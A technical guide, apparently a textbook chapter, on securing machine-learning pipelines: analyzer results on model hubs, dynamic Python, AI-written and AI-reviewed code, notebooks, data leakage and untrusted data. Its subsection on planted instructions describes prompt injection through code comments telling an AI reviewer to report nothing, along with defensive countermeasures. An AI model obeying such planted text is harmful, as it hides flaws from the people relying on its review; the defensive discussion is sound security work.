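| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 46.15% | 38.46% | 0% | 11.53% |

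Among the three large hubs, OpenCSG has by far the highest share under Bandit but the lowest under the other three tools, so a ranking of hubs by safety would mostly reflect the choice of tool.

The percentages also say little about danger until one looks at which rules produced them. On Hugging Face, a single rule dominated the output of each tool:

| Tool | Most frequent rule | Alerts | Share of the tool's alerts |
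|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Use of `assert` | 74,298 | 78.16% |
| Semgrep | NumPy in PyTorch code | 1,946 | 42.29% |
| CodeQL | Timing attack against secret | 34,132 | 98.48% |
| YARA | JT 3D visualization format | 24,778 | 82.54% |

An `assert` stops the program if a condition is false. Bandit warns about `assert` because Python removes these statements in optimized mode, including any used as security checks. Most model code probably uses `assert` to check the shape of an array, and losing that check would rarely help an attacker.

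The Semgrep rule is unrelated to attacks. Trail of Bits puts the rule, *numpy-in-pytorch-modules*, in the category "performance" and gives it no CWE number. Mixing NumPy and PyTorch can slow a model down or, at worst, interfere with its export to another format. A similarly named Trail of Bits rule, *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets*, is in the security category because it detects poor random numbers (CWE-330), but the study's figures suggest that the 1,946 alerts came from the performance rule. If those alerts had carried CWE-330, it would have been the most common weakness in Semgrep's results for Hugging Face, but it is not among the top three.

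Siddiq and colleagues report as a main result that unsafe deserialization made up 65% of Semgrep's findings on Hugging Face. Their counts imply about 4,600 alerts in all, of which only about 2,650 had a CWE number. The 1,737 deserialization alerts are 65% of the alerts with a CWE number and 38% of all alerts.

CodeQL's timing rule flags comparisons that take slightly longer when more of a guessed secret is correct. Language-model code is full of variables with "token" in their names, meaning a piece of text. A tool that recognizes secrets by name can mistake these for login tokens, which would explain many of the 34,132 alerts, though the study does not test this. The same confusion probably inflates Bandit's 10,097 alerts for hard-coded passwords, because that check also matches variable names against a list of words that includes "token". GitHub's *CodeQL query help for Python* does not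 list the timing rule in its standard sets, so a team with the usual setup would not see the timing alerts.

The rule YARA matched most often is meant to recognize engineering drawings, not Python files. Its next most common matches on Hugging Face, 1,260 each, were for code that detects the virtual machines VirtualBox and QEMU. Some malware checks for virtual machines to avoid running where an analyst might be watching. In their results, Siddiq and colleagues describe these matches as indicators rather than confirmed malicious behavior, but their conclusion counts them as malicious code, which the evidence does not support.

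Some less frequent alerts deserve more attention. On Hugging Face, Bandit reported 3,803 downloads without a fixed version, which would break the team's rule on commit identifiers. Semgrep reported 1,557 uses of PyTorch functions that rely on pickle and 494 uses of `eval`. It is unknown how many of these an attacker could exploit. Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 90.79% of Bandit's alerts were correct, but a correct alert about an `assert` can still be irrelevant to security.

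CodeQL found much less unsafe deserialization than Semgrep. On Hugging Face, the weakness was not among the three that CodeQL reported most often, the third of which had only 26 alerts. One likely reason is that model code usually unpickles a file from its own repository, and CodeQL does not treat a local file as untrusted. But a user who downloaded the repository from a stranger should not trust that file.

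Taint analysis assumes that the programmer is honest and the input is hostile. With custom loading code, however, the programmer may be the attacker, who can simply include a command that uploads the user's keys rather than plant a subtle flaw. A low count of weaknesses is therefore poor evidence that downloaded code is harmless.

Siddiq and colleagues also ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, four scanners that Hugging Face or its users apply to uploaded files. The scanners found nothing in the code that runs at load time. They mainly inspect serialized model files, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the Python files next to the model are safe.

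The hubs do little to fill this gap. Siddiq and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, only Hugging Face documented automatic security scanning of uploads, and its scans look for known patterns. OpenMMLab relies on its maintainers to review contributions. No hub isolated custom code while it ran. In the 612 developer discussions the study examined, many users wrongly believed that agreeing to trust a model's code only lets the library read its metadata. The team has to run the analyzers itself, on the exact version it intends to load.

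### Sorting the findings

Bandit produced about 95,000 alerts in 2,824 Hugging Face repositories, an average of 34 per flagged repository. Nobody will read that many carefully, so a team needs a fixed order for reviewing them.

The team first checks the **reachability** of each finding. For each program, it lists the entry points, such as the server's request handlers, the training script and any file that a library imports automatically. A finding in code that no entry point reaches can wait. Deleting unreachable code from the deployed image is better still, because then nobody has to rely on the call graph being right.

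The reviewer should next assess **severity**, using the tool's label only as a starting point. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two scores for the Meta vulnerability, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The study by Siddiq and colleagues lists Bandit's pickle check as high severity on one hub and medium on another. The reviewer should ask who controls the data that reaches the flagged line, and what the program could do if an attacker took it over. A flaw is more serious in a worker with cloud credentials than in a script that draws charts.

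**Suppression** is for findings that the team has examined and decided to accept. A comment in the code tells the tool to skip that line, and a second comment records why:

```python
# Accepted: bytes come from pickle.dumps on the previous line.
# Reviewed by M. Okafor, 2026-12-01. Review again if data comes from elsewhere.
return pickle.loads(data)  # nosec B301
```

The comment should name the specific check, because a bare `nosec` would also hide any other problem that Bandit later finds on the line. A reason such as "false positive" is too short for the next reviewer to tell whether it still holds.

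Applied to the worker's four Bandit findings, the procedure gives this result:

| Finding | Reachable? | What an attacker could do | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 13, unpickling | Yes | Run any command on the worker | Fix now: send JSON and raw image bytes |
| Line 14, `assert` | Yes | Stop the worker with a message that has no image | Fix next: return an error and keep running |
| Line 6, unpickling | Yes | Nothing, since the program made the bytes | Suppress with the reason above |
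| Line 1, import | Yes | Nothing by itself | Turn off this check, since another covers the calls |

The `assert` on line 14 is a real fault, although Bandit gives it the lowest severity and most alerts of its kind are noise. Switching the rule off everywhere would remove 78% of the alerts in the Hugging Face data but also hide faults like this one. A reasonable compromise is to keep the rule for code that handles requests and disable it for model definitions.

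### What dynamic Python hides

Python lets a program choose modules and functions by name while it runs. The worker's line 13 could become:

```python
module = importlib.import_module(config["module"])
decode = getattr(module, config["function"])
request = decode(message)
```

If the configuration file contains the names `pickle` and `loads`, this code behaves as before. But the source code now has no call to `pickle.loads` for Bandit or a Semgrep pattern to match. CodeQL can trace `message` to `decode`, but it can't determine which function `decode` refers to. Somebody could also change the configuration after the analysis has passed.

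Honest machine-learning code does this all the time, for instance to select a model class by the name in a configuration file. Semgrep has a rule that flags imports whose name is not written out, and it was among the three most frequent on OpenMMLab. It tells a reviewer where the analysis stops, but not what the program will import. Often the team can rewrite the code so that the choices are visible:

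```python
DECODERS = {"json": json.loads, "msgpack": msgpack.unpackb}
decode = DECODERS[config["decoder"]]
```

An analyzer can now examine both functions, and a configuration file cannot select a third.

Programs can also replace functions while they run. After the line `json.loads = pickle.loads`, every call to `json.loads` in that program unpickles its input, and a rule that treats the function as safe because of its name will miss all of them. If a program builds source code as text and executes it, a dangerous call may not exist until the program runs.

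The same features leave gaps in a call graph. If a program picks a function by name, the graph may have no link to it, and triage may set aside code that does run. Siddiq and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound. A lower bound is fair for the amount of code that can run at load time, but there could still be fewer real vulnerabilities than alerts, because so many of the alerts are irrelevant.

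The team can forbid dynamic imports in its own code or limit them to a fixed list like the one above, but it cannot impose these rules on outside repositories. If the analyzer cannot resolve an import or function name in outside code, the team should treat that code as unchecked and keep it off the engineer's machine until someone has read it.

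## Using language models to write and review pipeline code

Language models now write much of the code that analyzers check, and they can do some of the code review that analyzers leave to people. Whether the example team can rely on them depends on how often a model writes code with weaknesses and how well a reviewing model finds them.

### How often analyzers flag AI-written code

Some researchers give models tasks that invite a particular mistake, then run static analyzers on the resulting code. *SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) gave nine Python tasks, each in 17 wordings, to six models, including Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) gave 26 Python tasks to four Claude models.

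In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that older GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models wrote from the functions' descriptions. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones, but in C it had fewer severe memory errors. The study also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 especially error-prone tasks.

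Other studies examine published code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covers 675 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that agents such as OpenAI Codex, Devin and Claude Code had submitted by August 2025. The researchers ran Semgrep on each project with and without the change, and counted only new findings. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) provides an older baseline, an analysis of 7,703 files from February 2024 whose comments credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT.

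| Study | Code | Analyzer | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | Python from six models | Bandit, Semgrep | 11–14%, depending on the wording |
| Surikov | Python from four Claude models | CodeQL, Bandit | 46% (Opus 4.8) to 69% (Haiku 4.5) |
| Improta and colleagues | Opus 4.8 on 600 hard tasks | Semgrep | About a third |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 AI pull requests | Semgrep | 15.4% |
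| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files from 2024 | CodeQL | 12.1% overall, 16–18.5% for Python |

Each study used different tasks and analyzers, so these rates can't be used to rank models. Comparisons within a study are safer. For example, Surikov counted an average of 0.82 findings per program from Opus 4.8 and 2.03 from Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks.

In the pull requests, 36% of the findings were regular expressions that an attacker could make very slow, 13% were command injection and 10% were path traversal. Maintainers merged 52% of the 675 requests, including many of the flawed ones.

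### Why a flag rate is not a rate of exploitable flaws

In the study by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 410 of the 515 programs that the analyzers flagged came from one task, loading serialized data. The analyzers flagged at least 80% of the programs written for that task. One of the Bandit checks involved, B403, reports any import of pickle, as it did on line 1 of the team's worker. A program that loads only its own files can therefore count as vulnerable.

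The analyzers also missed many vulnerable programs. Six of the nine tasks produced no flags, so the two researchers read 90 programs from those tasks and judged 24 vulnerable. Of the 15 sampled programs that build web pages, 14 let an attacker insert a script into the page. If the sample is typical, the analyzers missed about 740 vulnerable programs in those six tasks, more than the 515 they flagged in the whole study. A flag rate can help the team estimate how many alerts it will have to read, but not how many vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

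Having a model review and repair the code helps, though the gain is hard to measure. In Surikov's experiment, a reviewing model listed problems and the writing model fixed them, which reduced analyzer findings by 42%. Adding the output of CodeQL and Bandit to the instructions raised the reduction to 57%. The second figure probably overstates the benefit, because the same two analyzers supplied the hints and measured the result. Between 15% and 22% of repairs also introduced a type of finding absent from the original program, so the team should scan again after every AI-written fix.

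### What AI reviewers have found

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on machine-learning software. Its system, InfraScope, starts from a published vulnerability and searches similar projects for the same flaw in a different form. The test used eight known vulnerabilities and 20 projects, including NeMo, BentoML and LlamaFactory. The paper compares InfraScope with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter CodeQL's results. All three used DeepSeek-V3.2.

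| System | Real flaws | False reports | Known flaws missed | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384.4 |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 14.7 |

The known flaws include only those that at least one of the three systems reported, so the real number of misses could be higher. InfraScope missed many flaws because it stopped after three passes over each project. In one project, it found the missed flaws after eight passes, at about three times the cost.

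InfraScope found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, counting those from a separate test on the agent framework OpenClaw. Maintainers had acknowledged 11, and four had CVE numbers, three of them in NeMo. Dong and colleagues put the cost of mapping the 20 projects at $0.63. At the same token prices, InfraScope's whole run would cost less than $10 and Claude Code's less than $70, not counting the time people spent checking the reports.

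According to its makers, Antiproof, another AI system for finding vulnerabilities, found three in the inference server SGLang and one in Ray, which runs Python programs across many machines. Three of the four are unsafe deserialization. One involves `pickle.loads`, which the team's Semgrep rule already covers. The others involve `dill.loads` and `cloudpickle.loads`, which the team should add to the rule. This list of successes doesn't show how many false reports the system also produced.

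The largest public record covers open-source software in general. By November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, replied to 3,635 and patched 629 of the flaws. The 94.2% includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers will not fix. The rate may be lower among the remaining candidates, because the most severe ones go to review first. None of the published CVEs are in a machine-learning library, but some are in the image libraries ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR, which matter to a service that decodes strangers' photographs.

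DeepSeek-V3.2 is no longer a good guide to what such models can do. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey led by NIST researchers, concludes that AI agents, including those built on models anyone can download, can now find and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human help, and that their reports are correct as often as an expert's. In October 2026, one such agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, examined a production code base, and 94.5% of its reports were correct. These figures measure only the accuracy of the reports, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

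### A review procedure

Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general request to find vulnerabilities makes a model wander and produce many speculative reports. Narrow questions work better. For the team's worker program, a procedure along the same lines would be:

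1. Tell the model who controls each input. Anyone on the network can send bytes to port 5555, but only the team can change the configuration files.
2. Ask one question, such as whether bytes from port 5555 can reach a function that runs code. Require the file and line of every step from source to sink. A script can then reject reports that cite lines that do not exist.
3. Require a test that reproduces the flaw. In an isolated container, the test starts the worker and sends it a pickle whose only effect is to create an empty file. If the file appears, the flaw is real. The team keeps the test and runs it again after the fix.
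4. Ask a second model, with different instructions, to disprove the report. It may not add findings of its own.
5. Have a person read the path and the test result, then decide whether an attacker gains anything and what to fix.

Cloudflare found that the second model removed a meaningful share of the false reports that the first would have let through. It considers the most important stage to be the check on whether outside input reaches the flaw, and says that reports with a working proof take far less time to judge. It gives no figures for the individual steps.

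A reproducing test cannot remove every false report. Most of InfraScope's seven false reports passed the test because the dangerous operation did run, but was supposed to. One described a notebook tool that runs whatever code its user types. Steps 1 and 5 deal with such cases by establishing whether the person supplying the input already has the right to run code. A test that fails to reproduce a flaw is weak evidence that the code is safe, since the model may have set up the program incorrectly.

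### Varying answers and false alarms

A model can give different answers about the same code. Surikov ran each task ten times, and on average 81% of the runs reached the most common verdict. This figure covers writing and repairing code as well as reviewing it, so review alone could vary more or less. The variation hardly matters for a confirmed flaw, because anyone can rerun the test that reproduces it. A single clean run is less dependable and does not prove that a file is safe, so the team can run the review several times and pool the findings.

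Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises the related objection that models that catch nearly every real bug also report convincing flaws in already fixed code. The share of reports confirmed after human selection does not measure how often this happens. The team can measure it by giving the reviewing model code from before and after several known fixes and counting how often it still reports the old flaw in the fixed version.

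### Instructions planted in the code

A language model reviewing code also reads the comments and documentation, so whoever wrote the code can try to influence the review through prompt injection (CWE-1427). For example, a malicious publisher could add a comment saying that the security team has approved the file and that reviewers should report nothing. Bandit would ignore the comment, but a language model might follow it.

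There is little direct evidence. Lbath and colleagues cite a similar case in intrusion detection, where text inserted into a log misled a model. Dong and colleagues tested ordinary projects, not code written to deceive a reviewer, so their results may not hold for a repository from an unknown author.

The team can run one review pass with comments removed and compare the results, but this helps only in part because an attacker can also put instructions in strings or function names. A stronger protection is to let the model add findings but never dismiss an analyzer's alert or approve outside code. A planted instruction can then hide only what the other checks would also have missed. The reviewing agent also needs to run without credentials or network access, in case a planted instruction causes it to run a command or send out a file. Any text in the code that is addressed to a reviewer should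 count as a finding.

### Overloaded maintainers

False reports waste open-source maintainers' time. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports that were confirmed ranged from about 5% for curl, a data-transfer tool, in 2025 to 97% for wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Correct reports also create work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

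One response is to check AI-generated reports before sending them to maintainers with fixes. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the AI's findings and help with the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week of the effort, which used GPT-5.5-Cyber and other models.

By November, maintainers had fixed the bugs in 24% of the program's reports, according to Lbath and colleagues. The share was 25% for Anthropic's reports that outside firms had reviewed and 5% for those it sent directly. It was 94% for Google's Big Sleep, which had sent only 87 reports. The programs differ in their targets and in the age and severity of the bugs, so review may not explain the whole gap. If the team finds a flaw in a library it uses, it should still send the maintainers a confirmed report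 with the test and a proposed fix.

### Comparison with rule-based analyzers

Rule-based analyzers give more repeatable results and cover more code than language models. The same version of Bandit gives the same result on the same file, which makes it suitable for automatically blocking a change. It also scans every file it is given, whereas Cloudflare estimates that a single AI agent session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before its context window fills up.

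Language models have an advantage when a flaw spans several files or programs. In LlamaFactory, a tool for fine-tuning models, a web page let users enter the location of an adapter, a small add-on checkpoint. The program passed that location through several functions to `torch.load`, which could run code hidden in the file (CVE-2025-53002). InfraScope found the same flaw in a similar tool, ms-swift, where the web page puts the location into a command that starts a second program, which calls `torch.load`. No function call connects the two programs, so an analyzer that follows calls can miss the path. Bandit could flag the command and the `torch.load` call separately, but it would not show that one leads to the other.

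A programmer can add this connection to CodeQL as an extra taint step, but only after someone has noticed it. The team can use AI review to find such paths and then write a rule for each confirmed one, so that an ordinary analyzer checks for it in every later change.

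## Checking notebooks and data handling

An analyzer can enforce rules only in files it reads, and the example team's training code is in a notebook. A notebook divides code into cells, which the engineer can run one at a time in any order. A background process called the kernel keeps the variables in memory between runs. Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, saves a notebook as a JSON file that holds the code as quoted text, along with notes, images and each cell's latest output.

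### Getting an analyzer to read a notebook

Many scanners look only for files ending in `.py`. Selvi (2023) reported in *Using Semgrep with Jupyter Notebook files* that Semgrep skipped notebooks and so missed any use of pickle in them. The GitLab feature request *Enhance SAST to scan Jupyter notebook files* describes the same gap in GitLab's scanner. A user on Bandit's discussion page found a more misleading failure, in which the tool counted a notebook's lines as scanned but reported none of the known faults planted in them.

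Some tools now check notebooks directly. Ruff, a Python checker from Astral, has included them by default since version 0.6, and SonarSource documents notebook support in SonarQube Cloud. For other tools, Selvi suggests converting each notebook to a script with Jupyter's `nbconvert` command and scanning the script.

Shell commands need extra care because a line that starts with an exclamation mark goes to the operating system's shell, not to Python. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) shows a Google DeepMind notebook whose first cell installs packages this way, with a comment saying that people who work on their own machines should skip the cell. A reviewer cannot tell from the file alone whether anyone skipped it.

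`nbconvert` rewrites the notebook line `!pip install dm-haiku` as `get_ipython().system('pip install dm-haiku')`. A rule for `os.system` will not match this call, so the team should add a pattern for `get_ipython().system(...)`. Jupytext, another converter, turns lines that start with `!` into comments, which analyzers ignore.

Jupyter also accepts some commands, such as `pip install requests`, without the exclamation mark. Ruff skips any cell that contains such a command because its parser cannot read it, according to the project's *Detect and ignore Jupyter automagics*. The code formatter Black also skips these cells because it cannot distinguish the commands from invalid Python without a running kernel. The skipped cells often bring outside code onto the machine. The simplest rule is to ban installation commands in notebooks and keep packages in a locked dependency list.

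Saved output can also contain secrets. If an engineer prints a cloud key while debugging, then deletes the print statement without running the cell again, the key stays in the file. A reviewer can easily overlook it because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a regenerated image can show up as thousands of changed lines. The team should clear all output before each commit and run a secret scanner on the whole JSON file. Scanners miss some keys. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found many hard-coded tokens in applications on Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face already scans for them. If a key has reached the repository, the team must replace it, because the version history keeps a copy.

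### A result that depends on the order of the cells

This notebook follows the team's rule that a program must check a checkpoint's hash before loading it:

```
# Cell 1
path = "models/approved.pt"

# Cell 2
check_hash(path)     # stops with an error if the registry lacks this hash

# Cell 3
detector = load_checkpoint(path)

# Cell 4
path = "downloads/trial.pt"
```

An analyzer that reads the cells from top to bottom finds a check before the only load. But an engineer who wants to try another checkpoint might run cell 4 and then go straight back to cell 3.

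| Order of runs | File in `detector` at the end | Hash checked? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | `approved.pt` | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 | `trial.pt` | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 2 | `approved.pt`, because cell 2 stops with an error | Yes |

Jupyter numbers each cell by its latest run, so the second order leaves the numbers 1, 2, 5, 4 in the saved file. If the engineer then deletes cell 4, the only trace of it in the file is a gap in the numbers, but `path` still points to the trial file. *Plainbook* (2026) calls such leftovers hidden state and describes a notebook system that avoids them by always running cells in order.

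Estimates of how often people run notebook cells out of order vary widely. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) cites a figure of about 36% for notebooks on GitHub. *Analysing Python Machine Learning Notebooks with Moose* (Mignard, Costiou and colleagues, 2025) found it in only 3.1% of 5,000 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Kaggle can run a notebook from the top when saving it, which may explain the difference. Run numbers also don't show whether running cells out of order caused errors. *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions* (2020) replayed 666 recorded sessions and found possible errors from outdated variables in 117 of them.

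*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) presents a dynamic analysis that prevents these errors. It records which variables each cell reads and writes, and blocks a cell that overwrites something an earlier cell reads. It would block cell 4, because cells 2 and 3 read `path`. In 61 Kaggle notebooks, it flagged 203 cells. For at least 62% of them, rerunning cells changed a visible result, and 5% were false positives. The typical delay was 26 milliseconds per cell.

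FlowBook tracks variables and table columns, not files on disk, so it would not detect someone replacing `approved.pt` between cells 2 and 3. The team can close both gaps with a single function that reads the file once, checks the hash of those bytes and loads the same bytes. Before relying on any result, the team should also restart the kernel and run the whole notebook, although this can take hours if it includes a training step.

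### Test data that reaches training

A notebook can produce a misleading accuracy score even when its cells run in the right order. Data leakage here means that information from the test data reaches training, so the test score overstates how well the model will handle new data. The term can also mean the disclosure of private data, such as customers' photographs in a public storage folder. Access controls and secret scanning address that separate problem.

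Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, distinguish three forms of leakage. In overlap leakage, the same examples appear in the training and test data. In preprocessing leakage, a calculation over all the data, including the test data, affects the training data. In multi-test leakage, the developer repeatedly uses the same test data to choose between models, so that data no longer gives an independent result.

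Scaling before the split is a common case of preprocessing leakage. Suppose the engineer trains a small model on measurements of each photograph, one of which is brightness:

```
1  X, y = load_measurements()
2  scaler = MinMaxScaler()
3  scaler.fit(X)
4  X_scaled = scaler.transform(X)
5  X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_scaled, y)
6  model.fit(X_train, y_train)
7  print(model.score(X_test, y_test))
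```

The scaler subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. Suppose four photographs have brightness 10, 20, 30 and 110, and the split puts the last one in the test set. Line 3 uses all four, so the range is 100 and the training values become 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With only the training photographs, the range would be 20 and the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The test photograph has therefore changed the training data. It also looks less unusual than it should, because its scaled value is 1 instead of 5.

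The analysis by Yang and colleagues finds the leak without running the code:

1. It labels each operation on the data. `transform` handles each row separately, given a fitted scaler, while `fit` on line 3 combines information from many rows.
2. It finds the training data, `X_train`, from the call to `model.fit`, and the test data, `X_test`, from the call to `model.score`.
3. It traces both back through the split and the scaling to `X`.
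4. It reports preprocessing leakage, because `X_train` depends on a calculation that combined rows of `X`, and `X_test` comes from the same rows.

This is much like taint analysis, with test data as the source and training as the sink. To fix the leak, the engineer splits the data first, fits the scaler on `X_train` alone and then applies it to both sets.

Scaling often changes the score very little, but other steps, such as selecting columns, can change it a lot. Yang and colleagues generated 200 rows of random numbers with random labels, and used all the rows, including the test rows, to select the 25 most promising of 10,000 columns. A model trained on those columns scored 0.76 on the test set, although no model could truly do better than about 0.5 on random labels.

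The researchers checked the tool's results by hand on 100 notebooks. The tool finished analyzing 94 of them and reported 41 leaks, 40 of which were real. It missed 19 others, for a false-negative rate of 32%, while its false-positive rate was under 1%. It also reported leakage in 29.6% of 107,603 GitHub notebooks from 2021, and in 16.2% of the tutorials among them. Some of the multi-test reports may be wrong, because a developer can keep independent test data outside the notebook.

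*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts this analysis into a Visual Studio Code extension. The extension highlights each leak and offers a repair based on rules or generated by a language model. The evaluation used 31 files and three student volunteers, and relied on the 2022 accuracy figures instead of measuring accuracy again.

The repairs need review. In the paper's example of a repaired preprocessing leak, the code splits a variable, `X`, before defining it, and assigns the four results in the wrong order. This code would stop with an error if run as a script, but in a notebook it could use an old `X` from an earlier run. Truong and colleagues call their tool a boon to data security, but it does not check for exposed private data.

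### Code smells and facts about the data

A code smell is a pattern that suggests a fault without proving one, such as training a model without fixing the random seed. *Automatic Identification of Machine Learning-Specific Code Smells* (Hamfelt, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) presents MLpylint, a tool built to find 20 smells specific to machine learning. Fourteen have a clear pattern in the code. The tool reports the other six as "advice", because a developer has to decide whether the problem is real.

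The researchers ran MLpylint on 160 open-source applications with about 10 million lines of Python. The run took 36 minutes and produced 5,380 findings, a sample of which they then checked by hand.

| Type of finding | Total | Correct in the sample | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 2,874 | 351 of 351 | Uncontrolled randomness (1,796) |
| Advice | 2,506 | 254 of 345 | Data leakage (1,042), memory not freed (1,041) |

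A correct finding from MLpylint means only that the pattern is present. Hamfelt and colleagues leave the developer to decide whether a missing seed matters in a given program. They did not measure how many smells the tool missed. MLpylint reads only `.py` files, so the team would have to convert its notebooks first.

Fifteen machine-learning professionals at Ericsson, the telecommunications company where the research took place, tried the tool for a month. Thirteen agreed that it helped developers find and fix smells, and eleven were interested in using it further. One wrote that a specialist review was still critical.

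Some evidence links such smells to worse results. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (Mignard, Costiou and Etien, 2026) compared analyzer findings with competition scores for 265,363 Kaggle notebooks. Notebooks with more violations of machine-learning rules scored slightly worse, while general Python quality had almost no relation to scores. This is a correlation, and more skilled competitors also broke fewer of the machine-learning rules.

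Hamfelt and colleagues left out one well-known smell, unscaled data in a model that needs scaled data, because static analysis of the code cannot detect it. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) addresses this by letting the analyzer read the data file as well. Its example trains a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on two columns, `x1` and `x2`. The same code is correct if both columns run from 0 to 1, but if `x2` runs into the millions, it dominates `x1` and the model performs badly.

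The tool traces the training call back to the file it uses, loads a sample and tests it against a "contract" for that type of model. The contract for the support vector machine allows the overall sizes of the columns to differ by a factor of at most ten. If the program transforms the data before training, the tool uses written rules to work out the effect without running the transformation.

The prototype has 189 contracts. It found faults in five of 21 Kaggle notebooks. Seven of its 17 findings depended on the data, all in the same notebook, and five of those seven were correct. The other two were wrong because the sample happened to contain no missing values, so the tool wrongly flagged the step that fills them in as redundant. The test is too small to establish error rates. Because the tool opens data files, the team should not run it on a stranger's dataset until that dataset has passed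 the checks below.

### Incoming data as untrusted input

Four kinds of incoming data can harm the pipeline before training starts.

NumPy array files can contain pickled objects, so the download script should call `numpy.load(path, allow_pickle=False)`. `False` is the default in current versions, but writing it out makes it possible to check every call with a simple rule. If a file then fails to load, the team should reject it rather than set `allow_pickle=True`.

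An archive can contain an entry named `../../.bashrc`, which a program that doesn't check paths will write outside the intended folder. GitHub lists a CodeQL query for code that extracts tar files this way. In Python, `extractall(path, filter="data")` rejects such entries. Attackers could bypass this filter in versions with the flaw CVE-2025-4517, so the team also needs a patched Python and an account that can write only to the extraction folder.

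A small file can become very large when a script decodes or unpacks it. An image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up 7.5 GB in memory at three bytes per pixel, but if it is all one color, the compressed file can be a tiny fraction of that size. The script should stop a download at a fixed number of bytes, read the image's dimensions before decoding it, and limit both the number of files in an archive and their total unpacked size.

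Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and someone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve different images from it. If the publisher supplies a hash for each image, the download script can reject any file that does not match. This check also rejects harmless images that a site has resized or recompressed. Without published hashes, the team can detect only changes made after its own first download, so it should keep that copy. The script should also refuse links to addresses inside the team's own network, including links that redirect there.

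### Validation while the pipeline runs

Once files are safe to open, the pipeline can check their contents each time a new batch arrives. For the web images, the rules might be:

| Check | Rule | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Each record has an address, download time, hash, width, height and list of boxes, all of the right type | Reject the record |
| Ranges | Each box has a positive area and lies inside the image; each label is on the approved list | Reject the record |
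| Duplicates | No two images share a hash; near-identical images go into the same set | Keep one copy, or move images before training |
| Version | The dataset's hash matches the one in the registry | Stop training |

The duplicate check also catches overlap leakage that code analysis misses, such as when two websites publish the same photograph and one copy ends up in each set. For the version check, a program lists every file with its hash, sorts the list and hashes the result. Changing any image or label changes this final hash. The registry should store the final hash under an account that cannot edit the data, because otherwise an attacker could change both the data and the hash.

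Checks on whole batches need a threshold. Suppose each batch has 10,000 images and 2% normally show a traffic cone, so the team expects 200. If images are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A limit three standard deviations above the average is 200 + 3 × 14 = 242, which about one batch in 740 will exceed by chance. If the team applies similar limits to 80 labels, it should expect a false alarm about every nine batches.

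An attacker who adds 10 mislabeled cones to each batch raises the average only to 210, well within the limit. A running total catches this sooner. After 18 batches, the attacker has added 180 images, just over three standard deviations of the total (3 × 14 × √18 ≈ 178). The comparison works only if the team keeps the original 2% as its baseline instead of updating it with the altered batches. Real web images also arrive in clusters, so the team should estimate the variation from past batches it trusts. An attacker can still swap labels without changing the totals, and poisoned images can pass every check in the table.

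### Security faults and errors of correctness

A security fault lets someone do something without permission. A correctness error makes the result wrong without giving anyone new access, but an attacker may still be able to exploit it.

| Fault | Kind | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickled array, or archive that writes outside its folder | Security | Run code or overwrite files |
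| Key in a notebook's code or output | Security | Use the team's cloud account |
| Oversized file | Security | Exhaust memory and stop the pipeline |
| Changed link with no hash check | Security | Replace training images |
| Data leakage | Correctness | Make a weak model look accurate |
| Missing random seed | Correctness | Pass off a tampered result as ordinary variation |
| Missing range check | Correctness | Submit one extreme value that squeezes all the others together during scaling |
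| Missing duplicate check | Correctness | Submit many copies of an image to give it more weight |

Data leakage can matter even without an outside attacker. Yang and colleagues note that a supplier whose contract sets an accuracy target has a reason to report an inflated score. A buyer can protect itself by testing the model on data the supplier has never had.

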